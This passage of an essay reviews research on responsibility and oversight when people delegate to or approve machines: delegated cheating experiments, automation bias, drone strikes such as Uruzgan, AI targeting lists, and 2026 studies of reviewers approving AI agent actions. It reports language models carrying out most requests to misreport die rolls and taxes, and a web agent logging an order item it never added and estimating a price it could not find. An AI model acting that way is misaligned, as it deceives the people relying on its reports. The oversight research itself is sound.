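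One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment of a patient would be futile. It predicts well for groups of patients but is less suited to judging individuals, and its designers intended it only for consultation. Cummings worries that after many accurate predictions, overworked staff could start to accept its output by default and then feel that the computer had decided to turn off life support.

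Cummings's other example is a missile-planning program built on Microsoft Excel. Its likely user is a mid-career officer with the authority to choose targets, and its help feature is a cheerful cartoon dog. She argues that such a friendly picture could add to planners' detachment from the deaths they are planning.

Cummings didn't test either example. She presents the buffer as a possibility and supports it with other people's findings, some of which fit better than others. In interviews, 29 male computer science students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. This is evidence that people blame computers, but not that they behave worse when they can blame one. She also cites Milgram, writing that 70% of teachers refused when the learner was in sight. That figure matches the version in which they had to hold the learner's hand to the shock plate.

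The claim about the dog would be easy to test by comparing planners who see it on the screen with planners who don't. Removing the dog changes no facts, so both groups would have the same evidence.

### Cheating through a machine

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people behave worse when a machine acts for them. In the first experiment, 597 Americans played a game that paid them for ten reported die rolls, from one cent for a 1 to six cents for a 6. Everyone had the same rolls, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

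Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others had to leave the reporting to a simple computer program, and the researchers varied how these participants instructed it.

| How the participant reported | Honest participants | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Typed in each result | 95% | 90–98% |
| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | about 75% | 67–81% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | about 50% | 43–60% |
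| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% | 8–19% |

In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. Honesty among those who did was almost the same as in the table.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by plausible deniability. People dislike seeing themselves as dishonest, which discourages cheating. To cheat with rules, a participant has to write something like "if the die shows 1, report 6". With the dial, she moves a pointer towards profit and can tell herself that the program worked out the rest. She probably knows what it will do, since a separate group of participants mostly predicted correctly how a program trained on each set of examples would behave.

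Some of the drop to 15% probably reflects how many ways the dial offered of being slightly dishonest. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so someone who set it at random would count as honest 14% of the time. The choices clearly weren't random, though, because at least 28% of the dial group picked the most dishonest setting. The main results also held when the researchers analysed the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories.

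Plausible deniability also can't explain why honesty fell from 95% to 75% among people who wrote rules, because they had to spell out every lie in advance. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this result. It may be the study's best evidence that people feel less like the author of an act when a machine performs it, but it is indirect. When the researchers asked participants about their moral emotions at the end of each study, they found no clear pattern in the answers.

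The researchers predicted that more people would delegate when vague instructions could give them cover, but in the second experiment about half delegated regardless of the interface.

### When people give instructions in words

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, which can be as vague as a dial setting. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll game, both for a human agent and for a machine. By the writers' own classification, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, about the same as with explicit rules, which suggests that vagueness alone is not enough to encourage cheating. The writers did not ask for significantly more cheating from machines than from people.

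Perhaps people feel that a request they write, even a vague one, is their own, whereas the dial's options are already worded for them. The writers may also have judged their own instructions leniently. Independent raters thought 40% of the instructions asked for cheating, more than the writers reported, mainly because the raters saw more requests for partial cheating (25%, against the writers' 10%). Some writers may have hinted at cheating without admitting it to themselves, which would be a form of plausible deniability.

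In a further experiment, participants earned money by sorting numbers and then had an agent declare their income for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They intended human agents to declare 85.0% of it and machines 82.9%, a statistically reliable but small difference. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, Rahwan suggests that people may ask AI systems for things they wouldn't ask of another person. The written instructions give that idea little support, but a supplementary study gives it more. When participants picked an agent after seeing its past reports, they preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

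The agents differed far more than the instructions did. According to the institute, human agents carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating in the die-roll game and 26% in the tax game, although they earned a bonus for complying. GPT-4 carried out 93% and 61%. Three other models also usually complied. The most effective remedy was an explicit ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message. General reminders about honesty did much less for most of the models. All four models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. But a human assistant who refuses an order provides a check that the person giving it never had to design, and if software complies instead, the approval prompt may be the only check left.

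### From giving instructions to approving actions

These participants initiated the cheating, profited from it and knew it was cheating. A reviewer instead responds to a proposal that software has written, gains little by approving it, and may be unsure whether it is harmful. She is less tempted than they were, but can more easily regard the act as somebody else's. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

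The result for explicit rules seems most relevant to a detailed approval prompt. The rule writers knew exactly what the program would report, yet the share who were honest was a fifth lower than among people who typed in the numbers themselves. So even a reviewer who reads an exact description of a deletion may be more willing to approve it than to carry it out herself.

A vague prompt is more like the dial. Someone who approves "Tidy up inactive customer records" can truthfully say afterwards that nobody mentioned refunds. The statement of consequences removes that excuse. By analogy, some reviewers would approve the summary but refuse the full statement, even if they had already suspected that refunds were involved. A researcher might then conclude that the statement had informed them, when it had really made them admit their suspicion.

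Other experiments suggest that the machine itself matters less than Cummings feared. In *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018) used a version of the dictator game, in which people divide money with somebody who has no say. Each participant made the decision jointly with either another person or a machine. Participants felt no less responsible or guilty with a machine, and the slight difference in their choices was not significant. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, in *Algorithms as partners in crime*, likewise found that people decided in much the same way whether a machine or another person could correct them. Both results count against the idea that people shift more responsibility onto computers than onto other people. They are still consistent with Bandura, since sharing a decision might weaken responsibility equally with either kind of partner.

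### Automation bias

A reviewer can also approve a harmful action because she thinks the machine is right. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without seeking or heeding contrary evidence. It produces errors of commission, in which people act on a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

In the classic 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, participants tracked a target on a screen while monitoring a set of gauges, with a computer aid that sometimes gave wrong directions. Cummings reports that 39 of 40 participants made errors of commission, even though they could check the gauges, which contradicted the aid. The figure doesn't show how often each person made such errors.

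Benk and Miller's 2026 word-list experiment found a subtler effect, a shift in criterion (the threshold for saying "yes") among people who saw an AI system's recommendations. For someone with a sensitivity of 1 and no initial leaning either way, a shift of 0.3, near the top of the experiment's measured range, would raise correct "yes" answers from 69% to 79% and mistaken ones from 31% to 42%. Such a shift makes a person readier to say yes in general, even without following any particular piece of bad advice.

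In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), Leib, Köbis and colleagues gave participants advice written by AI or by people before a decision in which they could be dishonest. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), the AI advice could encourage dishonesty but largely failed to encourage honesty. If the same holds for approving AI actions, a confident recommendation to proceed would do more harm than a warning would do good.

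### Trust and responsibility as rival explanations

Trusting the agent and feeling less responsible for it both lead to a quick yes. A simple model makes it clear why they are hard to tell apart. Suppose a reviewer approves an action whenever:

benefit > p × r × harm

Here p is the chance of harm as the reviewer sees it, and r is the share of responsibility she feels, from 0 to 1. Suppose approving an action saves $10 and the possible harm is $1,000. If she feels fully responsible, she approves when she puts the risk below 1%. If she feels only a quarter responsible, she approves when she puts it below 4%. A colleague who feels fully responsible, but trusts the agent so much that he sees a 4% risk as 1%, will approve nearly the same actions. Feeling less responsible and underestimating the risk would both raise a reviewer's criterion, so measuring d′ and c can't distinguish them.

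Researchers could separate these explanations by asking reviewers to estimate the risk before they decide. If people approve more of an agent's proposals than of a colleague's and also think them safer, trust is the likely explanation. If they rate the risks the same, something other than trust explains the difference. A second test would make the harm certain and obvious, so that trust could not affect the decision, and compare people who approve the action with people who must carry it out by hand. The comparison between typing false die rolls and writing false rules comes close to this test, and people behaved worse when they wrote rules.

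Uhl, Krügel and Ostermaier varied what they told people about an algorithm that gave ethical advice, and concluded that people trust AI too much. They recommend better education about how such systems work, which could correct a reviewer's estimate of p but gives her no obvious reason to feel more responsible.

Making people answer for their decisions might help with both. Cummings describes a 2000 experiment in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had participants justify their strategies and results in a flight simulation. Those participants made fewer errors of omission and commission and performed better overall. Expecting to explain themselves may have made them feel more responsible, or it may just have made them check the instruments more often, which would have exposed the bad advice.

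Fear of blame can change independently of guilt. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, found in a laboratory experiment that decision-makers could escape punishment more easily by delegating to machines. A reviewer who expects the same leniency might approve a risky action without feeling any less responsible. To detect this, a study would have to vary whether anyone else will find out who approved the action.

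## Evidence from drone crews and targeting software

Drone crews kill people they see only on a screen, so they are an obvious place to look for Cummings's moral buffer outside the laboratory. But a crew in Nevada may watch one man in Afghanistan for weeks, and see him in more detail than a wartime bomber pilot ever saw a target. Writers disagree about whether killing this way is easy or unusually hard.

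### Two views of killing by screen

*Drones, information technology, and distance* (Coeckelbergh, 2013) sets out the case for each view. It begins with Aristotle, who held that people are responsible for an act only if nobody forced them and they knew what they were doing. Two men in a fist fight know what they are doing because each can feel the other's breath and see his pain, and this may stop the winner from killing. Spears, guns and bombs each removed some of that knowledge while keeping the fighter safer, and drones seem to complete the process. On this argument, a pilot who can't put herself in the victim's place can't take full responsibility for the strike and will find it easier to carry out.

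Coeckelbergh then revises the argument, because drone crews spend most of their time on surveillance. They watch people go about their days and can start to imagine what those people's lives are like, which he calls "empathic bridging". He takes his examples from press interviews with crews, and he accepts that this empathy doesn't generally stop crews from killing.

The second view has more support from people who have done the job. Lee's *The Distance Paradox* draws on 90 interviews with members of the Royal Air Force's Reaper drone community and on visits to its two squadrons. Physical distance between aircrew and target grew throughout the twentieth century, and emotional distance grew with it. Bomber crews over Cologne saw a burning city but no individuals. The paradox in the title is that Reaper crews are further away than any of their predecessors, yet at full zoom they see about as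 well as a First World War pilot did from 100 yards. Lee also quotes the researchers Blair and House, who argue that a crew's sense of closeness depends on how sharp the picture is and how long they watch.

Image sharpness and watching time vary between missions, so the two views may describe different missions. One crew may follow the same man for a month, while another watches some grey shapes for an hour. Neither view addresses which kind of crew makes better decisions.

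### Why distress afterwards does not show restraint beforehand

Writers often look to drone crews' mental health for evidence. *The Effect of Distance on Moral Engagement* cites a US Air Force study in which 4% of drone operators screened positive for a heightened risk of post-traumatic stress disorder. Estimates for veterans of close combat in Iraq and Afghanistan ranged from 12% to 17%. When Air Force researchers asked crews what caused their stress, they mostly named long hours, changing shifts and too few staff.

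The incidents that affected Lee's interviewees most involved killing or badly injuring someone, or watching an atrocity they had no power to stop. One sensor operator, who controls the drone's camera, spent three days canoeing and abseiling with children from his local school. Eighteen hours after he got home, he was at work watching a prisoner being beheaded. These accounts don't necessarily contradict the surveys, since shift work can be the most common source of stress even if killing is the most severe.

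The low rate doesn't show that killing by drone is easy on the crews. They face no danger, and danger is a major cause of the disorder, so they could have a lower rate even if killing troubled them just as much. Crews who fear losing their security clearance may also hide their symptoms.

Distress also doesn't show that crews hold back. Crew members distressed by a strike have usually already taken part in it, and they could have been eager to fire. Some of the distress has nothing to do with their own decisions, as with the beheading. The surveys also can't measure how many strikes crews argued against or called off, which is the best evidence of restraint.

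### A simulated drone and a choice of victims

In *Trolley dilemma in the sky*, Christen, Narvaez and colleagues (2021) recorded the decisions of 172 civilian students and 75 US Air Force cadets operating a simulated drone. In the military version, the drone fired a missile at five suspected terrorists. Participants then learned from a message that the five were friendly soldiers. They had ten seconds to redirect the missile, which would kill one person somewhere else, or do nothing and let the five die. In a second version, the missile carried water to a forest fire and five firefighters had walked into its path. A control group only chose whether to photograph five people in a park or one.

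Each participant faced the choice three times. The single person was first a peer, then a commander or other superior, then a member of the participant's family. As that person became more important to them, fewer participants redirected the missile, and those who did took longer to decide. Among the civilians, the drop was much steeper in the military version than in the firefighting one. Among the cadets, direct comparisons showed no significant difference between the two versions, but with only 22 and 26 people in those groups, the test could easily have missed one.

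The order never changed, so practice or fatigue may account for some of the trend. The experiment also provides little evidence about displays, because it varied who would die and the purpose of the mission but kept the picture much the same. It is relevant here mainly because people decided differently when they knew whom they would kill, though nothing suggests that they saw that person more clearly.

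### Unidentified bystanders

In *What I don't know can hurt you* (2024), Danielson, Conway and Vonasch studied what happens when people don't know whom they would kill, in a series of studies with 2,204 participants. In the first study, 464 Americans read about a pilot who could bomb a farmhouse. A member of the Islamic State group (ISIS) who made chemical weapons was inside with one other person. The researchers varied what participants learned about the second person.

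| Second person in the farmhouse | Participants who said the pilot should fire |
|---|---|
| Another ISIS soldier | 77.9% |
| Nobody knows who it is | 58.5% |
| Farmer who profits from the war | 31.8% |
| Innocent farmer | 24.2% |

Leaving out the bystander's identity more than doubled support for the bombing, compared with stating that he was innocent. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose that people treat an unidentified bystander as an enemy soldier with probability p and as an innocent farmer otherwise. Then:

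58.5 = p × 77.9 + (1 − p) × 24.2

This gives a p of about 0.64. When the researchers asked another 93 Americans, 61% said the unidentified person was a member of ISIS, and their average estimate of the likelihood was 58%. So participants may have cared about the bystander as much as anyone else did but assumed he was probably an enemy. Some may also have decided to bomb and then adjusted their estimate to fit that decision. Those who favoured the strike put the likelihood at 71%, and those who opposed it at 46%.

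The assumption is hard to call a mistake. The farmhouse was imaginary, so nobody can say who was in it, and a person found with a weapons maker might well be his colleague. The researchers tested this objection by varying how close the bystander was to the target, which made no difference.

In a British replication with 297 people, only 32.5% supported bombing the unidentified bystander, not significantly more than supported bombing an innocent one, and only 37% assumed he belonged to ISIS. Danielson and colleagues suggest that the British were less inclined to see a whole enemy population as a fair target. All the participants were members of the public, and trained crews might be more or less willing to fire.

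### Uruzgan, February 2010

The record of one real strike is detailed enough to trace how facts went missing as information passed from person to person. The US Army's inquiry runs to about 2,000 pages, including 57 interviews. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the official transcript of what the drone crew said to each other and over the radio in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*.

Before dawn on 21 February 2010, US special forces and Afghan troops landed near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a Taliban explosives factory. The troops intercepted radio messages calling on fighters to attack them. A few miles to the north, an American aircraft spotted vehicles heading towards the troops. *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) reports that the passengers were Hazaras, an ethnic group that the Taliban persecuted. They were travelling together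 in the dark for safety.

The people deciding what to do about the vehicles were spread over two continents. A Predator drone crew in Nevada filmed the vehicles, while video analysts in Florida watched the same pictures and typed messages to the crew. The crew spoke by radio to a controller on the ground, who worked beside the special forces team's commander. The commander had to decide whether to strike. The Los Angeles Times' *Civilian contractors playing key roles in U.S. drone operations* (2011) reports that the lead analyst was a civilian contractor. She had no direct line to the controller.

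*Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay by the geographer Derek Gregory in Geographical Imaginations, matches the typed messages to the radio calls. It shows what happened to three questions on the way to the commander.

At 05:34, the pilot and the sensor operator thought they saw a rifle. The analysts typed that a man in the back of a truck had a "possible weapon", and the pilot passed this on, including the word "possible". Two minutes later, a regional headquarters logged a report from the ground commander that aerial surveillance had positively identified 43 to 55 people in two groups carrying weapons, a claim that one possible rifle could not support. By the end of the morning, the crew had counted three rifles and the analysts had agreed, but nobody found any weapons in the wreckage.

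At 05:36, the analysts typed that at least one child was beside a vehicle, and soon afterwards that there were two. The crew didn't believe it. The pilot wanted to know why the analysts hadn't written "possible child", and why they were so quick to report children but not rifles. He then told the controller that there were "two possible children". He later told the inquiry that crews added "possible" when they were unsure of an analyst's call. At 05:40, the analysts typed that a man had helped a child into a vehicle. The crew thought they saw a struggle, and the pilot reported the "potential use of human shields" without asking the analysts.

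About two hours later, the crew passed on a count of 21 "military-age males", no women and two possible children. The controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator guessed they were about 12, and the pilot said "early teens". The analysts agreed, then revised their count to one adolescent. The controller replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous, though the pilot had not said this one was armed.

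Shortly before 07:00, after two fighter jets flew over, the vehicles turned west, away from the troops. The controller wondered whether they were avoiding contact or circling round to attack from the side (flanking). The lead analyst typed that the vehicles seemed to be leaving, and then that they were too far away to be flanking. The crew replied that it was too soon to tell. The pilot never passed the analyst's view to the controller.

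The helicopter crews that carried out the strike had no access to the drone's video. They also believed that the troops were already under fire, because a precautionary request for air support had turned into an emergency call by the time it reached them. Dead Wild Roses' blog post *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015) quotes a published account in which the crews heard before firing that there were 21 military-age males and at least three positively identified weapons, with no mention of adolescents or children.

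| | Analysts' message | Crew's report to the controller | What the helicopter crews heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Possible weapon | Possible rifle | At least three weapons, positively identified |
| Children | Two children, later one adolescent | Two possible children, later one adolescent | Nothing |
| Direction | Leaving, too far away to flank | Analysts' view left out | Taliban manoeuvring towards the troops |

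The helicopters attacked at 08:46, when the vehicles were 21 km from Khod. The crews stopped firing when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, and village elders named 23.

When the pilot first reported weapons and children to the controller, both were described as "possible." Later reports treated the weapons as fact and left out the children. No single person made that change, and each step can look reasonable on its own. A controller who hears "possible" attached to both may fairly worry more about the rifle.

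### Who had the clearest view

This case doesn't fit simple versions of either view of drone killing. The crew watched the vehicles for more than three hours, but close observation did not make them reluctant. One of them remarked that a truck would make a beautiful target. When the passengers stopped to pray, the crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. When no weapons were visible, the crew supposed that the men had hidden them under their clothes or left them in the vehicles. The analysts in Florida watched the same video and were much more cautious, so the screen can't explain the crew's eagerness either.

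The two groups had different jobs, and only the crew talked to soldiers who expected an attack. The pilot told the inquiry that treating the vehicles as a threat was the "conservative" choice because it kept those soldiers safe. In signal detection theory, he set a permissive criterion because he thought wrongly sparing an enemy would be worse than wrongly attacking a civilian. That judgment was easier to defend while the vehicles were approaching than after they had been driving away for well over an hour. One of the analysts said the crew's desire to attack got in the way of its assessments.

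The pictures were also poorer than "long, close video" suggests. For much of the time, the crew watched infrared images from about 14,000 feet through a narrow field of view, so they may never have had the kind of view Lee describes.

Holder emphasizes the rules more. To attack legally, the Americans had to identify weapons, military-age men and hostile movement. He argues that they worked through these requirements without seriously asking whether the passengers were civilians. The transcript mostly supports him. The crew discussed whether the vehicles were leaving, but assumed that the people leaving were insurgents. A colonel at Bagram Air Field also seems to have considered only the risk to people outside the vehicles. He told the inquiry that the screen showed vehicles on empty roads with no villages nearby, and he concluded that there would be no significant collateral damage.

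The inquiry found no breach of the laws of war or the rules of engagement. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), it criticised the drone crew for reporting inaccurately and for ignoring or playing down signs that the vehicles were harmless, and headquarters staff for failing to analyse the situation properly. It concluded that the commander did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* is more critical of the commander, reporting that both he and the pilot disregarded the analysts' warnings about children. The transcript is consistent with both accounts, since the controller beside the commander heard about "possible children" but never heard how sure the analysts were.

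Uruzgan is a single case, famous because it went wrong. Crews may pass on doubtful sightings in the same way before many strikes that turn out to be justified. The case can show how a doubt gets lost, but not how often that happens or how much harm it causes.

### Lists and scores made by software

In Uruzgan, people did all the summarising. Newer systems use software to suggest targets, and the person who approves them may start from a name and a score.

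The best-known account concerns Lavender, a system that Israel's military allegedly used in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published *"Lavender"* in +972 Magazine, based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They alleged that the system scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. They said the army approved its wide use after checking a sample of several hundred names by hand and finding about 90% correct. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

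Israel's military denied this, saying that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must examine each target independently.

If the officers were right that the list had 37,000 names and 10% were wrong, it contained about 3,700 people who were not militants. Checking whether a target is male would catch the women among them but none of the men, so the reviewer's sensitivity for male targets would be zero, however carefully they made that check. These figures come from anonymous testimony that the military disputes, not from an inquiry.

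Even people who have formed their own view may give it up when software contradicts it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, students took part in a simulated drone mission with 12 destinations. At each one they saw eight grey images, for about two-thirds of a second each, and had to tell enemies from civilians. A robot then gave an answer, which was in fact random. When it differed from theirs, the students changed their minds in most cases. The images were deliberately hard to read, so some deference made sense for anyone who believed the robot could see better. The study is a clear example of automation bias, but the students were untrained and no real lives were at stake.

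Less is settled about Maven, the US military's targeting system, supplied by Palantir. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

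The deaths at the school are therefore much better established than Maven's role in them. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that pace doesn't establish Maven's role, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before. If outdated intelligence was the cause, the file itself was wrong, so a reviewer could have read an accurate summary of it and still approved the strike, and a more vivid display of the same information would not have helped.

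### What carries over to office and coding agents

The loss of doubt between messages applies most directly to AI agents, because they increasingly work in teams and pass messages to each other. In the customer database example, one agent might report that 37 customers "appear to have open refunds". A second agent, planning the deletion, might shorten this to "possible issues with a few accounts". The approval prompt might then read "4,120 inactive customers identified". Like the helicopter crews, the reviewer would see a precise number and no sign that anyone had raised a concern.

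The effect of labels may carry over too. "Military-age male" describes someone's sex and rough age, but a listener can hear it as an answer to whether he is a fighter. Similarly, "inactive customer" describes when somebody last logged in, but it can come across as a judgement that nobody will miss the record. The bystander studies suggest that people fill such gaps with assumptions. In an office, people would probably assume that the person doesn't matter, rather than that he is an enemy, but either assumption makes approval easier. Nobody has tested this with agents.

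Office work also lacks other features of the military cases. The drone crew believed that waiting could get soldiers killed, whereas a database clean-up can usually wait. The crew also couldn't find out who was in the vehicles by looking harder, but a company can check its own records to see who is owed a refund. An office reviewer therefore has less excuse for approving an action without knowing the facts, provided she has the means and time to check.

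The distance paradox hardly applies to people who approve an AI agent's actions. It depends on watching particular people for hours or months, while approvers typically see no people and spend a few seconds on each decision. Their work is more like the 20-second checks the Israeli officer described, except that most of what they approve is harmless.

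## Experiments on people reviewing AI agents

The evidence so far comes mostly from people who gave electric shocks, reported die rolls or watched trucks from a drone. In 2026, four research teams had people review the work of AI agents. Their studies were small, with at most 80 participants each, and measured different things. Only one varied what an approval prompt showed and counted what people approved.

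### One request on four displays

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each 12 requests from an agent. The agent worked with email and calendars, cloud documents or purchasing, in workflows of up to 12 steps. Half of the requests would have broken a restriction set by the user. Each volunteer saw one of four displays, with 20 people per display, and the group made 960 decisions in total.

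In the invoice case from earlier, the user wants the auditor to get summary totals only, but the agent asks to send a file built from raw invoice rows. The first display gives a short description of the pending action. The second adds the exact inputs, such as the file name and the recipient. Neither shows that anything is wrong. The third adds the user's restriction and a complete log in time order, so a careful reader can find the entry showing that raw rows were selected, connect it with the file, and compare the file's contents with the restriction.

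The fourth display contains the same facts as the third but connects them for the reader. A statement just above the buttons begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows", and adds that approval would transfer the file to the auditor. It doesn't call the transfer a violation, so reviewers still have to compare the statement with the restriction themselves.

Hossain and colleagues based this display on four principles. It quotes the user's restriction word for word, so that reviewers don't have to rely on memory. It names the exact tool, file and recipient, taken from a software record rather than the agent's own description. If any of these change after the review, the system checks again. The display also describes the combined effect of the pending action and the relevant earlier steps in a single statement. It links each claim to the log entries that support it and marks where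 evidence is missing.

The table gives the results. The last two rows are calculated from the pooled approval rates, using the earlier formulas for sensitivity and criterion.

| | Short description | Exact inputs | Restriction and full log | Statement of consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe approval rate | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate approval rate | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
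| Comprehension score | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| Median decision time | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Reported workload | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.26 | 1.45 | 1.60 | 1.77 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Reviewers approved more than half of the harmful requests when they saw the short description, and about a quarter when they saw the statement of consequences. With the statement of consequences, they also refused more harmless requests, 17 out of 120 instead of 10.

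### More discerning or just stricter

Reviewers shown the short description rejected 45% of harmful requests and 8.3% of harmless ones. The corresponding z values are −0.126 and −1.383, so d′ is −0.126 + 1.383 = 1.26 and c is −½(−0.126 − 1.383) = 0.75. For the statement of consequences, the z values are 0.701 and −1.073, so d′ is 1.77 and c is 0.19. Reviewers who saw the statement were therefore better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and less inclined to approve requests overall.

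According to the formulas, a change in the criterion alone would have cut the unsafe approval rate from 55% to about 33%, but it would also have lowered the legitimate approval rate to 79%. A change in sensitivity alone would have cut unsafe approvals only to about 45% and raised legitimate approvals to 95%. So most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from reviewers being stricter, while their greater sensitivity kept them from blocking much more legitimate work.

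The evidence is also stronger for the shift in criterion than for the gain in sensitivity. Even if all the decisions were independent, the 0.52 gain in d′ would have a margin of error of about ±0.54, so the true gain could be zero. The 0.57 drop in c would have a margin of about ±0.27. Each person made 12 decisions, so the decisions were not independent and the true margins are wider.

This is the most direct evidence that a short, abstract prompt makes people more permissive when they review an agent. But it doesn't show that the abstract wording was responsible, because the short description also left out facts. The first two displays omitted the user's restriction that the auditor should receive only totals, so reviewers who saw them had no obvious reason to refuse the file. Unsafe approvals fell by 30.8 points between the first display and the last, and adding facts accounts for 22.5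 of those points.

Reviewers leaned towards approval with every display. Half of the requests were harmful, so if approving a harmful request is as bad as rejecting a harmless one, the best criterion is 0 at any level of sensitivity. Reviewers came closest to 0 with the statement of consequences. They may have expected harmful requests to be rarer, as they probably are at work, which would make some leaning towards approval reasonable.

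The usefulness of the display also depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose that a company's reviewers handle 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and approve them at the rates in the experiment. Replacing the short description with the statement of consequences would stop about 6 more harmful actions, but it would also cause about 57 more needless refusals and take almost five more hours of reviewers' time. The change would be worthwhile if the harmful actions did serious damage, such as deleting databases, but not if they only misfiled invoices.

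### The same facts in a different arrangement

The log and the statement of consequences were matched on the evidence they gave reviewers. Reviewers approved 39 of 120 harmful requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the statement. After adjusting for differences between people, tasks and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

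Rearranging the facts may therefore have helped a good deal or not at all. The effect on harmless requests is just as unclear. Approvals fell by an estimated 1.7 points, with an interval from a drop of 10.9 to a rise of 7.5. The researchers also hadn't registered their analysis in advance. If the true rates are 32.5% and 24.2%, an experiment would need about 76 people per display, each judging six harmful requests, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than the 20 Hossain and colleagues had, and the number would rise further once the calculation allowed for differences between people.

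The evidence that the statement saved time is somewhat stronger. People decided about 5 seconds faster with the statement than with the log (interval 0.1 to 11 seconds). They also scored 5 points higher on comprehension, though this could be chance, and their confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. They did not find the work noticeably easier, so they seem to have done less searching but about as much reading.

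The statement did not help reviewers catch violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display. The sample is very small, but the result is plausible, because one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through three or four files.

The statements the volunteers read were all true. In real use, software would have to work out the consequences, and reviewers would not see any it missed. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitoring software separately on 120 prepared violations. It detected 107, missed 7, and reported insufficient evidence for the other 6. It also raised false alarms on 5 of 120 harmless cases.

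When the researchers removed the software's record of earlier steps, it had much the same trouble as a person who sees only the next step. It detected 16 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, compared with 69 when it had the record. When they removed the comparison with the user's restriction, it detected 30 of those 80, and false alarms rose to 15 out of 120. A general warning that an action is sensitive can't replace checking the action against the user's specific restriction.

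The complete monitor prevented more unauthorised effects than any of the displays when it was used to block actions automatically. Without any human reviewer, it cut the number of test runs with an unauthorised effect from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent, and from 58 to 7 for another. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks. The agents were small models in prepared scenarios, and the monitor had a complete record of what they did. When parts of the record were missing and the system blocked any action it couldn't classify, the share of harmless tasks completed fell to 76.7%.

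Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers notice when a statement of consequences is wrong. Hossain and colleagues suggest testing this next, because a confident but mistaken statement could cause the automation bias that their design is supposed to prevent.

### Checking a web agent's answers

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested displays that contained mistakes. They ran three studies with 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The participants used Magentic-UI, a research interface for an agent that browses the web. The interface shows the agent's plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

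In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks and reviewed its work as it went along. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Of the 12 completed attempts, 10 ended with a wrong answer. The most common reason, which occurred six times, was that the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant used the agent to order a pizza, garlic puffs and fries. The log listed all three items as added to the basket, and the participant believed it, but the browser showed only two.

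Some participants noticed errors and accepted them. One saw that the agent was using an unofficial website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. Another noticed that the agent had found only five of the six required recipes and considered that good enough. An observer who counts both cases as missed errors may be measuring a difference in standards rather than inattention.

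The second study compared three shorter displays, which the researchers made by hand for tasks the agent had already finished. A flowchart showed the main steps. A written explanation of the answer linked its claims to screenshots, like citations. A third display listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct and then the assumptions the agent had made, such as that a family buying museum passes would bring no guests. The full log was always available beside these displays.

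| Display | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on correct answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the process | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| Explanation with citations | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

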